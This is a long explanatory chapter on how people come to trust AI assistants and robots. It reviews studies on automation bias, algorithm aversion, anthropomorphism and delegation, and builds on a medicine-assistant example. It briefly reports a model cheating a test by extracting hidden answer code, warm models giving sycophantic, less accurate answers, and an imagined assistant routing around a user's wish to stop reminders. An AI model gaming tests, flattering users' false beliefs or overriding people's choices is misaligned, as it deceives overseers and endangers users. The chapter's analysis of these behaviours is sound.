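Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, if the assistant stops releasing the blood thinner without reporting it, the daughter may not check the dispenser, where the tablets are piling up. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. For example, if the assistant tells the daughter to give her mother two tablets, she may do so even though the box says one.

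In their review of the psychological research, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) cite simulated flights in which people made more errors of both kinds with automated recommendations than without them. Everett and colleagues think people may feel less accountable when they can assign responsibility to a machine. In a simulated drone strike, people helped by an AI did feel less responsible for their decisions.

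Tedium could cause the same errors. If the assistant makes one wrong release in 500, a daughter who checks all four daily releases will find a mistake about once every four months. She may well stop checking long before she finds the first one, even if she feels fully responsible for her mother.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known demonstration of overtrust, which used a staged fire. Participants followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it. For some participants, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

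In the Georgia Tech study *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated emergency, including the 13 who had just watched it perform poorly. The robot, lit with red lights, pointed to an exit at the back of the building. Participants could instead have left through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs. From the 13 who had seen the robot perform poorly, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that at least 79 per cent of people with that experience would follow it in the same situation.

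Georgia Tech counts 42 volunteers in all, which leaves 16 for the follow-up studies. In some of these, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In others, it made an obvious error during the emergency, pointing to a dark room where furniture blocked the way. Most of the people it sent towards the dark room did not leave by the safe way they had come in, but some of them may have stood and waited instead of obeying it. The university reports only that "some" still followed its directions.

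In the main experiment the robot pointed to a real exit, so following it would not have harmed anyone. The result is still worrying because the robot's bad performance minutes earlier made no visible difference to whether people followed it. Participants may have reasoned that a robot built for emergencies would know the exits even if it was poor at finding conference rooms, but their only evidence for this would have been the words on its side.

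Other evacuation studies found much less obedience. Georgia Tech reports that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports simulations in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner found only one experiment outside his own research group that used a physical robot and human evacuees. The robot got only about 12 per cent of the evacuees to follow it.

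Wagner, who also worked on the staged fire, warns against assuming that people would behave in a real emergency as they do in a laboratory. The experiment is better evidence about people who are alone, short of time and facing a machine that seems to be in charge. The mother would be in a similar position if she felt chest pain at night and the speaker told her to lie down.

### Rejecting a machine too quickly

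Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people can also trust a machine too little. In five studies, participants chose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a person's, and could earn money if the forecasts they chose were accurate. Before choosing, some saw the algorithm make forecasts, some saw the person do so, some saw both, and some saw neither. Those who had seen the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it do better than the person.

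The three researchers' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. This is undertrust, because the algorithm was still the better forecaster and the participants gave up money by rejecting it. The daughter would do the same if she cancelled an assistant after one late tablet and went back to a paper chart that she forgets twice a month.

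People can react too much or too little to a machine's mistakes. Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly after errors, especially on tasks that seem easy, but participants in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues seemed to react too little.

A person can also reject a machine before it has made any mistakes. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) report nine studies on decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred that machines not make these decisions, even when they learned the outcome was good. The aversion was linked to the belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Machines were somewhat more acceptable when they only gave advice.

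This may not be undertrust. If people expect a machine to make worse moral decisions than it does, better information could correct them. But the mother may object to a machine deciding whether she should keep living at home, however good its decisions are, because she thinks a person should have to face her and explain. A better success rate wouldn't answer that objection, so it isn't a calibration error.

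People may also be more open to machine advice than their opinions suggest. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which people from several cultures reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after hearing advice from either. The mother might likewise say that no machine should advise her about moving into a home, and still be swayed if one did.

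### Why the experiments disagree

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found a preference for machines. In most of its six experiments, people made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph or how popular a song would be, then received advice and could revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

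Part of the disagreement probably comes from whether participants had seen the algorithm perform. Logg and colleagues gave people no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy, so nobody saw it fail. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen no forecasts were more willing to choose the algorithm than people who had seen it perform. Many people may therefore favour an algorithm at first and turn against it once they see its mistakes.

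In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, people's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. So a daughter with no medical training might accept an answer from the assistant that a retired nurse would wrongly dismiss.

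The tasks were different too. A person's weight has a correct value, and most people will accept that a program might be good at estimating it. The choice of whether to send a patient home to die involves values as well as facts, so people can accept a machine's prognosis and still want a doctor to decide.

None of this explains why people who had just seen the robot fail followed it through the smoke. Urgency might, since people in simulations without a realistic emergency distrusted the robot, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. But the simulations also lacked a physical robot, so the comparison can't show whether urgency or the robot's physical presence made people follow it.

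### Judging character as well as performance

Most of these experiments test whether people judge a machine's performance correctly. Everett and colleagues argue that trust in AI is also about morality. They define moral trust as the belief that a system is sincere and ethical, meaning that it follows moral norms and tries to do good. People can trust a system in this way even if it has no moral character, as long as they judge it as if it did.

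Perceived morality matters more to people's trust in some systems than in others. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint on 20 AI systems in which perceived performance was a better indicator of trust in Google Maps than perceived morality, while the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones. They also cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in automated vehicles better than trust in robots and chatbots. The daughter might therefore judge the dispenser by its record and the voice by how well-meaning it seems, although both belong to the same product.

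Her impression of the voice could easily be wrong. Another preprint in the review suggests that people see sycophantic AI tools, which tend to agree with their users, as more intelligent and more moral. If the mother says she feels well enough to skip her blood thinner and the assistant agrees, she may take the agreement as kindness. In terms of the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, she would have noticed a relevant cue but mistaken a reason for distrust for a reason to trust.

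The way researchers measure trust can hide such mistakes. One widely used questionnaire adds up responses to statements such as "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" to give a single score. Two users could get the same score because one admires the assistant's accuracy and the other its honesty. If they were wrong, each would need different evidence to correct the mistake.

How a supplier describes its product may also affect trust. In a survey of 48,340 people around the world, respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI. The medicine assistant is both, so a supplier that calls it a "health system" instead of a "chatbot" might win more trust without improving the product.

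Everett and colleagues add that people's trust can depend on what they want. People are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. They also trust self-driving cars more for other people than for themselves. This is uncomfortable for families, because the daughter is choosing an assistant to manage her mother's tablets. She could check her judgement by asking whether she would let it manage a blood thinner she was taking herself.

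### How much people delegate in practice

Before AI agents were in common use, *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) surveyed people on how much of a task they would want to give to AI, across 100 tasks. People rarely wanted AI to have full control and usually preferred to lead the work with a machine's help. The survey also covered their motivation to do each task, its difficulty, its risks and their trust in AI to do it. Of these, trust was most closely related to how much they would delegate.

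These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the people giving them had never used the systems they were imagining. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead examines what people do with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users must approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take all actions without their approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent.

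Experienced users also stepped in more often. They interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

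That would be a sensible response to experience, but the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed, so they don't prove that trust became better calibrated. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it before their 750th session, and some of the increase may come from their absence.

Anthropic also argues that users give its models less autonomy than they could handle, which would be undertrust. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, whereas METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person almost five hours. Anthropic says the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how long the tasks take a person. An even chance of success is also a poor reason to stop supervising, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people delegating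 more.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) later analysed about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, which is close to open delegation.

People who knew more about the task delegated more work with each instruction. The agent took about 5 actions per message from a novice and about 12 per message from an expert. On the strictest measure, 15 per cent of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Claude rated both the users' expertise and most of the evidence of success from transcripts, so it may have taken a smooth session as a sign of expertise.

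The experts in this study seem to differ from the professional forecasters, who relied too little on an algorithm's advice, possibly because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a forecaster has to decide before knowing the answer. A daughter who asks about drug interactions also has to decide before knowing the answer. After 750 conversations with the assistant, she may have become more confident without learning how often it is wrong.

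## How seeing machines as persons distorts judgement

The medicine assistant speaks in a calm woman's voice, and after a few weeks the mother starts calling it Rose. She thanks it for her tablets and apologises when she keeps it waiting. When it gets a drug's name wrong, she tells her daughter that Rose must be having an off day. She now judges the software as she would judge a carer, although it has not changed.

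Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as intentions, feelings or character to something non-human. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* distinguishes anthropomorphism from the human-like features that designers build in. The supplier chose the voice, but the mother came up with the idea of an off day. People also see minds in things that nobody designed to look human, such as the "wrathful gods, fickle computers, and selfish genes" that Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) mention in *Social Cognition Unbound*.

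### Why people treat machines as persons

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed the best-known theory of anthropomorphism in *On seeing human* (2007). They explain it by three factors:

- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know more about people than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things. A voice, a face or a gesture brings it to mind.
- **Effectance motivation.** People want to understand and predict what is around them. When something behaves unpredictably, they are more likely to explain it by what it wants or thinks.
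- **Sociality motivation.** People want company, and those who lack it are more likely to find it in things that aren't human.

All three apply to the mother. The assistant talks to her, she can't tell why it sometimes rings the nurse and sometimes waits, and she lives alone. Her daughter hears the same voice but can read the log and has more company, so the theory predicts she will be less inclined to see it as a person. The two could disagree about the assistant even if they had watched it do the same things. The theory also suggests a partial remedy, which is to have the assistant explain in plain words why it rang the nurse.

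Nass and Moon (2000) give a different explanation in *Machines and Mindlessness*, which is that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. In one experiment they review, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did. In others, people returned favours to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them, and thought that a "specialist" television set provided better content than a general one.

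Nass and Moon argue that anthropomorphism can't explain why participants were polite to computers, since the participants knew that a computer has no feelings to hurt. They were polite out of habit, one so strong that a few social cues are enough to trigger it.

*Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) tested whether people who are polite to a computer are being polite to whoever wrote its program. Everyone had an identical session at a computer, but Sundar and Nass told some participants that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which should not have happened if people already had a programmer in mind.

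### Believing in a mind and responding to one

Someone can respond to a machine as if it had a mind without believing that it has one. The mother may thank Rose every morning and still say, if asked, that Rose is only a machine. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* reports that in one study, thinking about objects activated the parts of the brain that people use to work out what others are thinking. Epley takes this as a sign that seeing a mind in an object may be more than a metaphor. But a reader presumably uses the same parts of the brain to follow a character in a novel, without believing that the character exists.

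If the mother believed that Rose was fond of her, her daughter could perhaps change her mind by explaining how the software works. A habit of responding to software as if it were a person is harder to correct, because there is no false belief behind it. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) claims that everyone responds socially to computers and television, and that thinking about it doesn't stop them. That seems too strong. If the responses are mindless, paying attention ought to weaken at least some of them, and people who have used computers all their lives may have lost some of the habits that Reeves and Nass found in the 1990s.

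The habit of being polite to a machine can still distort the evidence about how well it works. If the assistant asks the mother "How am I doing?" at the end of each week, she may politely give it a higher score than she would report to her daughter over the phone. A supplier that collects ratings this way will overestimate how well its product works, and so will any family that reads them.

### Judging competence by a name and a voice

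In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third group had the same self-driving car, but the experimenters called it Iris, and a recorded woman's voice delivered nearly the same script. During the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers designed the crash to be unavoidable, and only one person, who was driving the ordinary car, escaped it.

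The researchers measured trust with eight questions, the change in each person's heart rate after the crash, and students' ratings of how startled the person looked on video. On the combined measure, people with Iris trusted their car more than people with the nameless self-driving car, by 0.48 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with Iris would show more trust than a randomly chosen person with the nameless car about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the name and voice had no effect. The two cars drove equally well, so the extra trust had no basis in skill. People also blamed Iris and its makers less for the crash.

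The result is hard to interpret. The two groups with self-driving cars differed mainly in their heart rates and in how startled their faces looked. Their answers to the questions did not differ significantly, although the paper's discussion says that people with Iris reported more trust. They may have stayed calmer in the crash because they trusted the car, or because a recorded voice is more soothing than an experimenter reading a script. And because both groups heard a script, one from the car and the other from a person, the study did not test a talking car against a silent one.

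Waytz and colleagues believe that the name and voice worked by making the car seem to have a mind. But their questions about its mind covered intelligence, awareness of its surroundings, and the ability to foresee events and plan a route. A driver could rate a good satnav highly on most of these, so the car may have seemed clever without seeming conscious.

A later experiment with language models supports that distinction. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people to rate how far a model had various mental states. The participants then made decisions, which they could revise after seeing the model's advice. Those who thought the model more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, took less. The study measured correlations, so it can't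 show that either belief caused people to accept or reject advice. But it counts against the idea that the more people see a machine as a person, the more they rely on it. The mother, for example, might doubt Rose's arithmetic because she thinks it has feelings.

Human-like features don't affect everything people do. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment in which students saw other participants' opinions in a text box, beside a stick figure or beside an animated character. They rated the animated character most trustworthy and competent, but conformed most to the text box. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot's appearance, whether human, mechanical or something in between, made no difference to how far the statement misled them.

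In those studies, a machine's appearance changed people's opinions or feelings about it more than their behaviour. With Iris, by contrast, the name and voice changed people's reactions more than their stated opinions. To find out whether a friendly voice makes patients rely on its product too much, a supplier therefore has to watch what they do when the product gives them a wrong answer, rather than survey them.

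Reviews that pool many studies also show mixed results. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect on how people perceived and responded to robots. The effect was most consistent for robots with a social role, and the analysis found no improvement in how well people performed tasks with them. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found that experiments on human-like features had mixed results, with several showing no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions. So a voice and a name can make a machine seem more competent than it is, but they don't reliably do so.

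### Forgiving errors and accepting apologies

People might also keep trusting a human-like machine after it has become unreliable. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments that tested this by giving participants gradually worsening advice from a computer, an on-screen character or a human. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, especially when participants were more uncertain. One explanation is that people expect mistakes from other people but not from machines.

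When all the advisers tried to repair trust the way people do, the difference between them largely disappeared. De Visser and colleagues present this as useful for designers, and it is if trust has fallen too far. But in these experiments the advice was getting worse, so the participants were right to lose trust in it. A design that slowed this loss of trust also kept people from noticing that the advice was getting worse.

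*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, a replication, found little sign of the effect. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The share of correct advice fell from 100 per cent to 67.5, then 50, and finally 0. The decline in trust varied by adviser, but there was little evidence that any adviser was protected from it. The replication used a different task and a fairly small group, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does mean that a friendly face won't necessarily keep people trusting a machine after a run of mistakes.

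In the earlier example, one mistake in 300 releases meant that the daughter needed about 170 more clean ones, or six weeks of tablets, before she could again put the assistant's failure rate below about 1 per cent. An apology from the assistant should not reduce that number, because a language model can produce the sentence "I'm so sorry, I'll be more careful" whether or not anything has changed.

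An explanation of the fault would be more useful to her than an apology. A message such as "I read 5 mg as 50 mg because the label had a smudge, and the supplier corrected this on Tuesday" gives her a claim she can test by showing the assistant another smudged label. If it reads that label correctly, she has some evidence that the fault was fixed, whether or not the message included an apology.

### Taking warmth for shared priorities

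People readily assume that someone who is kind to them is on their side. The mother may assume the same of the assistant, but she cannot tell from its friendly manner whose interests it puts first. A pharmacy chain could give the same gentle voice to an assistant that orders the cheapest suitable drug and to one that orders the most expensive.

The shape of a machine can have a similar effect. The Debrief reports a study of household robots in which participants saw three humanoid robots and one with mechanical appendages. They trusted the mechanical one less with every caregiving task. For lifting someone out of bed, this could be a sensible guess about what its arms can do. But they also trusted it less with personal information, which a robot doesn't need human-looking arms to protect. The participants seem to have judged how well it would keep information private partly by how likeable,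 intelligent and "alive" it looked.

Warmth in a language model can be a sign that it is less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer answers and compared them with the originals. The warm versions made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, including giving incorrect facts and poor medical advice and supporting conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

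Suppose the plain version of the medicine assistant answers 92 per cent of the mother's questions correctly. With the values used earlier (10 for a right answer, −40 for a wrong one and 5 for the daughter doing the job herself), delegating a question is worth 6 on average, so the daughter should delegate. If training the assistant to be warm lowers its accuracy by 10 percentage points, to 82 per cent, delegating a question is worth only 1 on average, and she should do the job herself. But she and her mother may well like the warm version better and trust it more.

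The errors would also come at bad moments. If the mother says she feels low today and is sure the blood thinner is to blame, she needs an assistant that will disagree with her kindly, but the study suggests that a model trained for warmth is especially likely to agree. The research on sycophantic tools suggests that people see agreement as a sign of good character, so they would then trust the assistant more because of its mistake.

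These results don't show that a warm assistant has to be less accurate. Good nurses are both warm and accurate, and a developer who trained for both might avoid the loss. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less accuracy. But a family can't tell from an assistant's voice how it was trained, so they should not count warmth in its favour until someone has tested that version's answers.

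One experiment in the systematic review found that warmth increased trust more than competence did when a chatbot was human-like, while competence mattered more when it was machine-like. If that holds for the assistant, giving it a human manner could change both how much the mother trusts it and what evidence she looks for. For example, she might judge Rose by how kind it seems, when she would have checked the tablets if they came from a plain dispenser.

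### How much does the wording matter?

Critics of the AI industry often object to phrases like "the system understands" because they expect such language to make the public trust machines too much. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 954 people and eight pairs of invented products, such as two online health checkers. Each participant read a short pitch for both products in a pair, one in human-like language and one in plain language, and chose between them. The human-like pitches used words such as "know" and "decide" or "monitor" and "choose", mentioned neurons, or described the product as "telling" users things.

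When people chose which product they would trust for themselves, they picked the one with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51 per cent. The difference from an even split was small enough to be due to chance. The split was almost the same when they chose which product would give other users better results.

In the combined results for personal trust, people preferred human-like language for recommender systems and personal assistants. They preferred plain language for drones in the first study, but not in the second, which used a different type of human-like wording for them. For health checkers, people showed no significant preference in either study. People aged 61 to 65 favoured the human-like descriptions, but with this many subgroups, one or two are likely to stand out by chance.

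The experiment gives good reason to doubt that human-like wording always increases trust, but it is weaker evidence that wording never matters. The pitches were under 80 words long, and "monitor" is such an ordinary word for what software does that many readers probably didn't notice anything human about it. Participants also had to pick one product from each pair, and some said they trusted neither and chose the less dangerous one. Finally, they read each pitch only once, which is very different from hearing a machine say "I was worried about you" every day.

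Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, tested whether calling AI "trustworthy", the word philosophers have argued about most, changes how people judge it. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then described AI systems that help drivers with planning, parking and steering. The label made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI when something went wrong, how accountable they thought it was, or how confident they would feel using it. Average blame on a five-point scale was 3.50 with "trustworthy" and 3.52 with "reliable".

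In a questionnaire afterwards, people who had read about "trustworthy" AI thought it would be easier to use and more benevolent. The benevolence result fits sceptics' fear that the word will suggest goodwill. But Dorsch and Deroy had predicted that the label would lower perceived benevolence, and this was one of 13 comparisons. If the label had no effect, 13 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would still produce at least one false positive about half the time. A new study would have to replicate the result before anyone could conclude that calling AI "trustworthy" makes people believe it is benevolent.

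### The case for human-like design

If a supplier responded to all this by removing the name, the voice and the small talk, the machine would be harder for the mother to use. Remmers (2019), in *The Ethical Significance of Human Likeness in Robotics and AI*, explains that people without technical training find machines easier to work with when they can use what they already know about dealing with each other. The mother can ask "Have I had my white one?" without learning a menu. Remmers adds that a machine needs surprisingly little resemblance to a person for this, and that social behaviour and apparently independent movement matter more than a human shape.

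Remmers also doubts that human-like design is deceptive, because people who talk to a social robot may be joining in a game of make-believe, like a child who comforts a doll. That seems right for someone who jokes with a robot vacuum cleaner. But he accepts a reply from Kate Darling, who writes about social robots, that these robots create an effective illusion of a two-way relationship. The supplier decides when Rose sounds worried, so the user doesn't control the pretence as a child does with a doll. Remmers lists emotional attachment, manipulation and unclear responsibility among the risks.

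Human-like features may also help people learn. *Driving With Agents* cites studies in which human-like agents improved people's engagement with learning systems and their attitudes towards them. These findings don't by themselves show that anyone learned more, because a student may enjoy a lesson without remembering any more of it. Engagement can still be valuable in the mother's case, because she can't benefit from even an excellent assistant if she unplugs it.

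Saffarini (2024) argues in *Trusting AI in High-stake Decision Making* that people will trust AI with important decisions only if developers make it seem human. People hesitate to trust machines because they see them as emotionless, inflexible and a threat to their own control. Better explanations don't remove these barriers, since most users don't understand or care how the software works. A good record could change their minds, but they have to start using the machine before they can see one. In his view, making the machine seem human gives people enough trust to start using it.

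The last step of this argument doesn't follow, because people can get initial trust from elsewhere. The mother might try the assistant because her pharmacist recommends it, or try it for a week while her daughter checks everything. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people took more advice from algorithms than from other people, even though the algorithms had no human-like features. Saffarini himself calls human likeness a "disguise" and says it doesn't make AI more trustworthy. If it wins people's trust as he hopes, it will win just as much trust for a bad assistant.

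Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, take a more useful position. They think people can't stop anthropomorphising robots, so it is pointless to tell them not to trust robots at all. Instead, they think designers should ask what the trust is for and aim for the minimum a robot needs to do its job. For the medicine assistant, this would justify a clear voice and ordinary conversation about tablets, but not having it tell the mother that it missed her while she was in hospital. That remark does nothing for her treatment and makes it harder for her to switch to a better product.

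### Missing real goals because the machine is not a person

After reading about Iris and the warm chatbots, the daughter may decide to treat the assistant only as equipment. This protects her from some mistakes but exposes her to another. Suppose she has the dose-first version, and her mother turns down the speaker to stop the reminders. The assistant then sends them to her phone, and when she switches that off, it asks the neighbour to knock.

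If the daughter thinks that software can't persistently pursue a goal, she will see three unrelated faults and try to fix each one. If she describes the assistant as trying to get the tablets taken, she will expect it to find a fourth route, perhaps by ringing her at work, and will change its goal instead of blocking one route at a time.

Someone can describe a machine as determined to reach a goal without believing that it feels determined. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, treating something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. Remmers mentions it as an explanation of why people find it easy to work with robots. Even if trusting a machine is a category mistake, it is reasonable to expect a system that selects steps towards a goal to keep selecting them when someone gets in the way.

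Refusing to describe machines in human terms can lead to worse precautions outside the home too. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by extracting hidden source code to find an expected answer. An engineer who insists that a program can't try to cheat might delete that file and look no further. One who describes the model as looking for whatever gets it a high score will also check the test software for bugs and the other folders for answers.

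### When a human description helps

Describing a machine in human terms helps when it lets people correctly predict what the machine will do in a new situation and a plainer description would not. It misleads when people use it to predict behaviour that nobody has tested. To check whether it helps, a user needs a plainer description and a situation in which the two lead to different predictions.

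Remmers imagines a robot that cleans the whole floor except for one small carpet in the colours of the national flag. Its owner might say that the robot respects the flag, or that its sensor mistakes those colours for an obstacle. Both explanations fit everything the robot has done so far. She could test them by putting down a towel with the same colours in a different pattern. If the robot avoids the towel as well, the sensor explanation is better, and she should have the sensor repaired.

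Remmers uses the story to draw a moral distinction between people and robots. If a human cleaner left the carpet dirty, his employer could argue with him but couldn't have his brain reprogrammed, whereas the robot's owner can have it fixed. So even if the explanation "it respects the flag" had predicted the robot's behaviour perfectly, that wouldn't have given the robot a person's right to refuse.

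"Rose wants Mum to take her tablets" would pass the test for the dose-first assistant, since it predicts the calls to the phone and the neighbour. "Rose is fond of Mum" also predicts that Rose would do something if Mum mentioned that the heating was off, and wouldn't sell her an expensive brand when a cheap one was just as good. The daughter can test both predictions, and she has to test the second even if the assistant passes the first, because fondness and fair dealing often go together in people but may come from separate instructions in a machine. Most words for human character cover several habits like this, and a machine can have one without the others.

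Human-like communication also needs to be tested. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, participants got advice from a system that appeared as either a realistic humanoid robot or a robot's camera eye. The theory behind the study predicts that the humanoid may look more trustworthy but won't help people decide when to accept its advice, because its appearance doesn't show when the advice is right.

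A hesitant tone can contain such information. Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, and that it hesitates over 8 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. When it hesitates, it is wrong 8 times out of 17 (47 per cent). When it doesn't, it is wrong 2 times out of 83 (about 2 per cent). The mother should therefore ring the pharmacist whenever it hesitates. If it hesitated at the same rate over right and wrong answers, it would sound just as thoughtful, but its tone wouldn't help her decide when to ring.

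The mother can also test her theory that Rose, the assistant, had an off day by showing it the same label the next morning. A tired human carer who misreads a drug's name will probably read it correctly the next day. If Rose gets the name wrong again, the mother should report the fault rather than wait for it to recover.

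## What would justify full trust

Suppose the medicine assistant has passed every test the daughter can set. It has dispensed tablets for a year without a mistake, answered a pharmacist's questions well and accepted every staged refusal. She still reads its log each evening and counts the tablets on Sundays, and she wants to know whether she can ever stop checking.

A person doesn't need to be certain about an autonomous machine before fully trusting it. Manzini and colleagues point out that the more evidence a trustor has, the less she needs to trust, so someone who was certain wouldn't need to trust at all. Nobody can be certain about software this complex anyway.

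Full trust could also mean handing over the job with no way to take it back, which people don't do with a good doctor either. Even a perfect record wouldn't justify that, because her mother's needs will change and the supplier may go out of business.

A more useful standard is delegation without routine checking. The daughter stops reading the log and counting the tablets, but she leaves the alarms on and can take the job back whenever she likes. Most people already trust their pharmacist this way.

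Whether she should stop checking depends on how much effort a check takes and how much loss it prevents. Suppose doing the job herself is worth 5, a success by the assistant 10 and a failure −40. If a check takes effort worth 0.5 and catches nine faults in ten early enough to put them right, each fault she catches saves 50. Checking is then worth the effort if more than about 1.1 per cent of jobs go wrong (0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 50)). Below that rate, she can reasonably trust an imperfect assistant in full. If a failure is worth −10,000, as with the blood thinner, she should keep checking until the error rate falls below about 1 in 18,000.

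### What has to be true, and who can show it

Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research set four conditions for an assistant to deserve trust. It must be able to do what it is supposed to do, and it must be aligned with its users' values and interests. Its developers must be competent enough to give it those abilities, and they must have the competence, motives and commitments to align it.

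The condition about motives matters most to someone who plans to stop checking. A pharmacy chain's assistant might order the cheapest suitable drug this year only because cheap drugs earn the chain more. The assistant would serve the mother well, but the daughter would have no reason to expect that to last.

A user can't see directly whether an assistant meets these conditions. Manzini and colleagues therefore count her trust as justified if she has good reasons to believe that the assistant is trustworthy, and they want evidence from three levels:

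- **Design.** Developers should test how people use the assistant as well as what it produces. They could also build in pauses at which the user reviews and authorises its actions. But they can't foresee every use, or what happens when many assistants compete, for instance for the same concert tickets.
- **Organisational practice.** A company can publish claims precise enough to be proved false, keep its testers independent of its builders, and monitor the product after release. But it also has commercial aims, and sometimes good reasons for secrecy.
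- **Outside governance.** Regulators, auditors and professional bodies can check that the company's own monitoring is sound, and give users a way to seek redress. They may still struggle to decide who is accountable when one company builds the model and another turns it into a product.

They consider even evidence from all three levels only a signal of trustworthiness, and they leave open how much testing is enough. Their paper is philosophical, so it doesn't test whether such evidence helps people judge assistants better.

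The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust* lists fewer prerequisites: explanations, recourse and human values. Recourse, a way to get compensation or have a wrong put right, makes it reasonable to trust a system that will sometimes fail. If the assistant orders the wrong brand and the chain refunds the money, the household loses very little. But no payment can undo a stroke, so recourse supports full trust in the ordering far better than in the dosing. Explanations can help the family show what went wrong if someone also keeps a record the assistant can't alter.

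### An assurance case for the medicine assistant

None of these lists shows whether the evidence about a particular machine is good enough. Safety engineers judge that with an assurance case, which sets out a claim about a system, the arguments for it and the evidence behind each argument.

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for an American defence research institute, Tate (2021) says a case for full trust must show that the system dependably does its job well, that it dependably avoids doing anything undesirable, and that the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. Designers can easily overlook the people. Tate cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinics.

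Different people also need different cases. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate notes that this was irrelevant to regulators, though it might have reassured the public. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) similarly distinguishes "hard" assurances, which engineers use for certification, from "soft" assurances meant to influence a user's trust. The assistant's message that all is well is a soft assurance, and the daughter should give it little weight unless she knows that the message would change if something went wrong.

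Suppose she wants to stop checking the blood thinner. She claims that if her mother misses a dose, someone will know within 12 hours.

| Argument | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant releases the tablet when it is due | The record of this version in many households | A new label or an update |
| An alarm detects a missed release | 300 blocked releases in the supplier's laboratory, all detected | The alarm may depend on the assistant |
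| Someone responds to the alarm | A monthly drill with the neighbour and the nurse line | The neighbour may be away |

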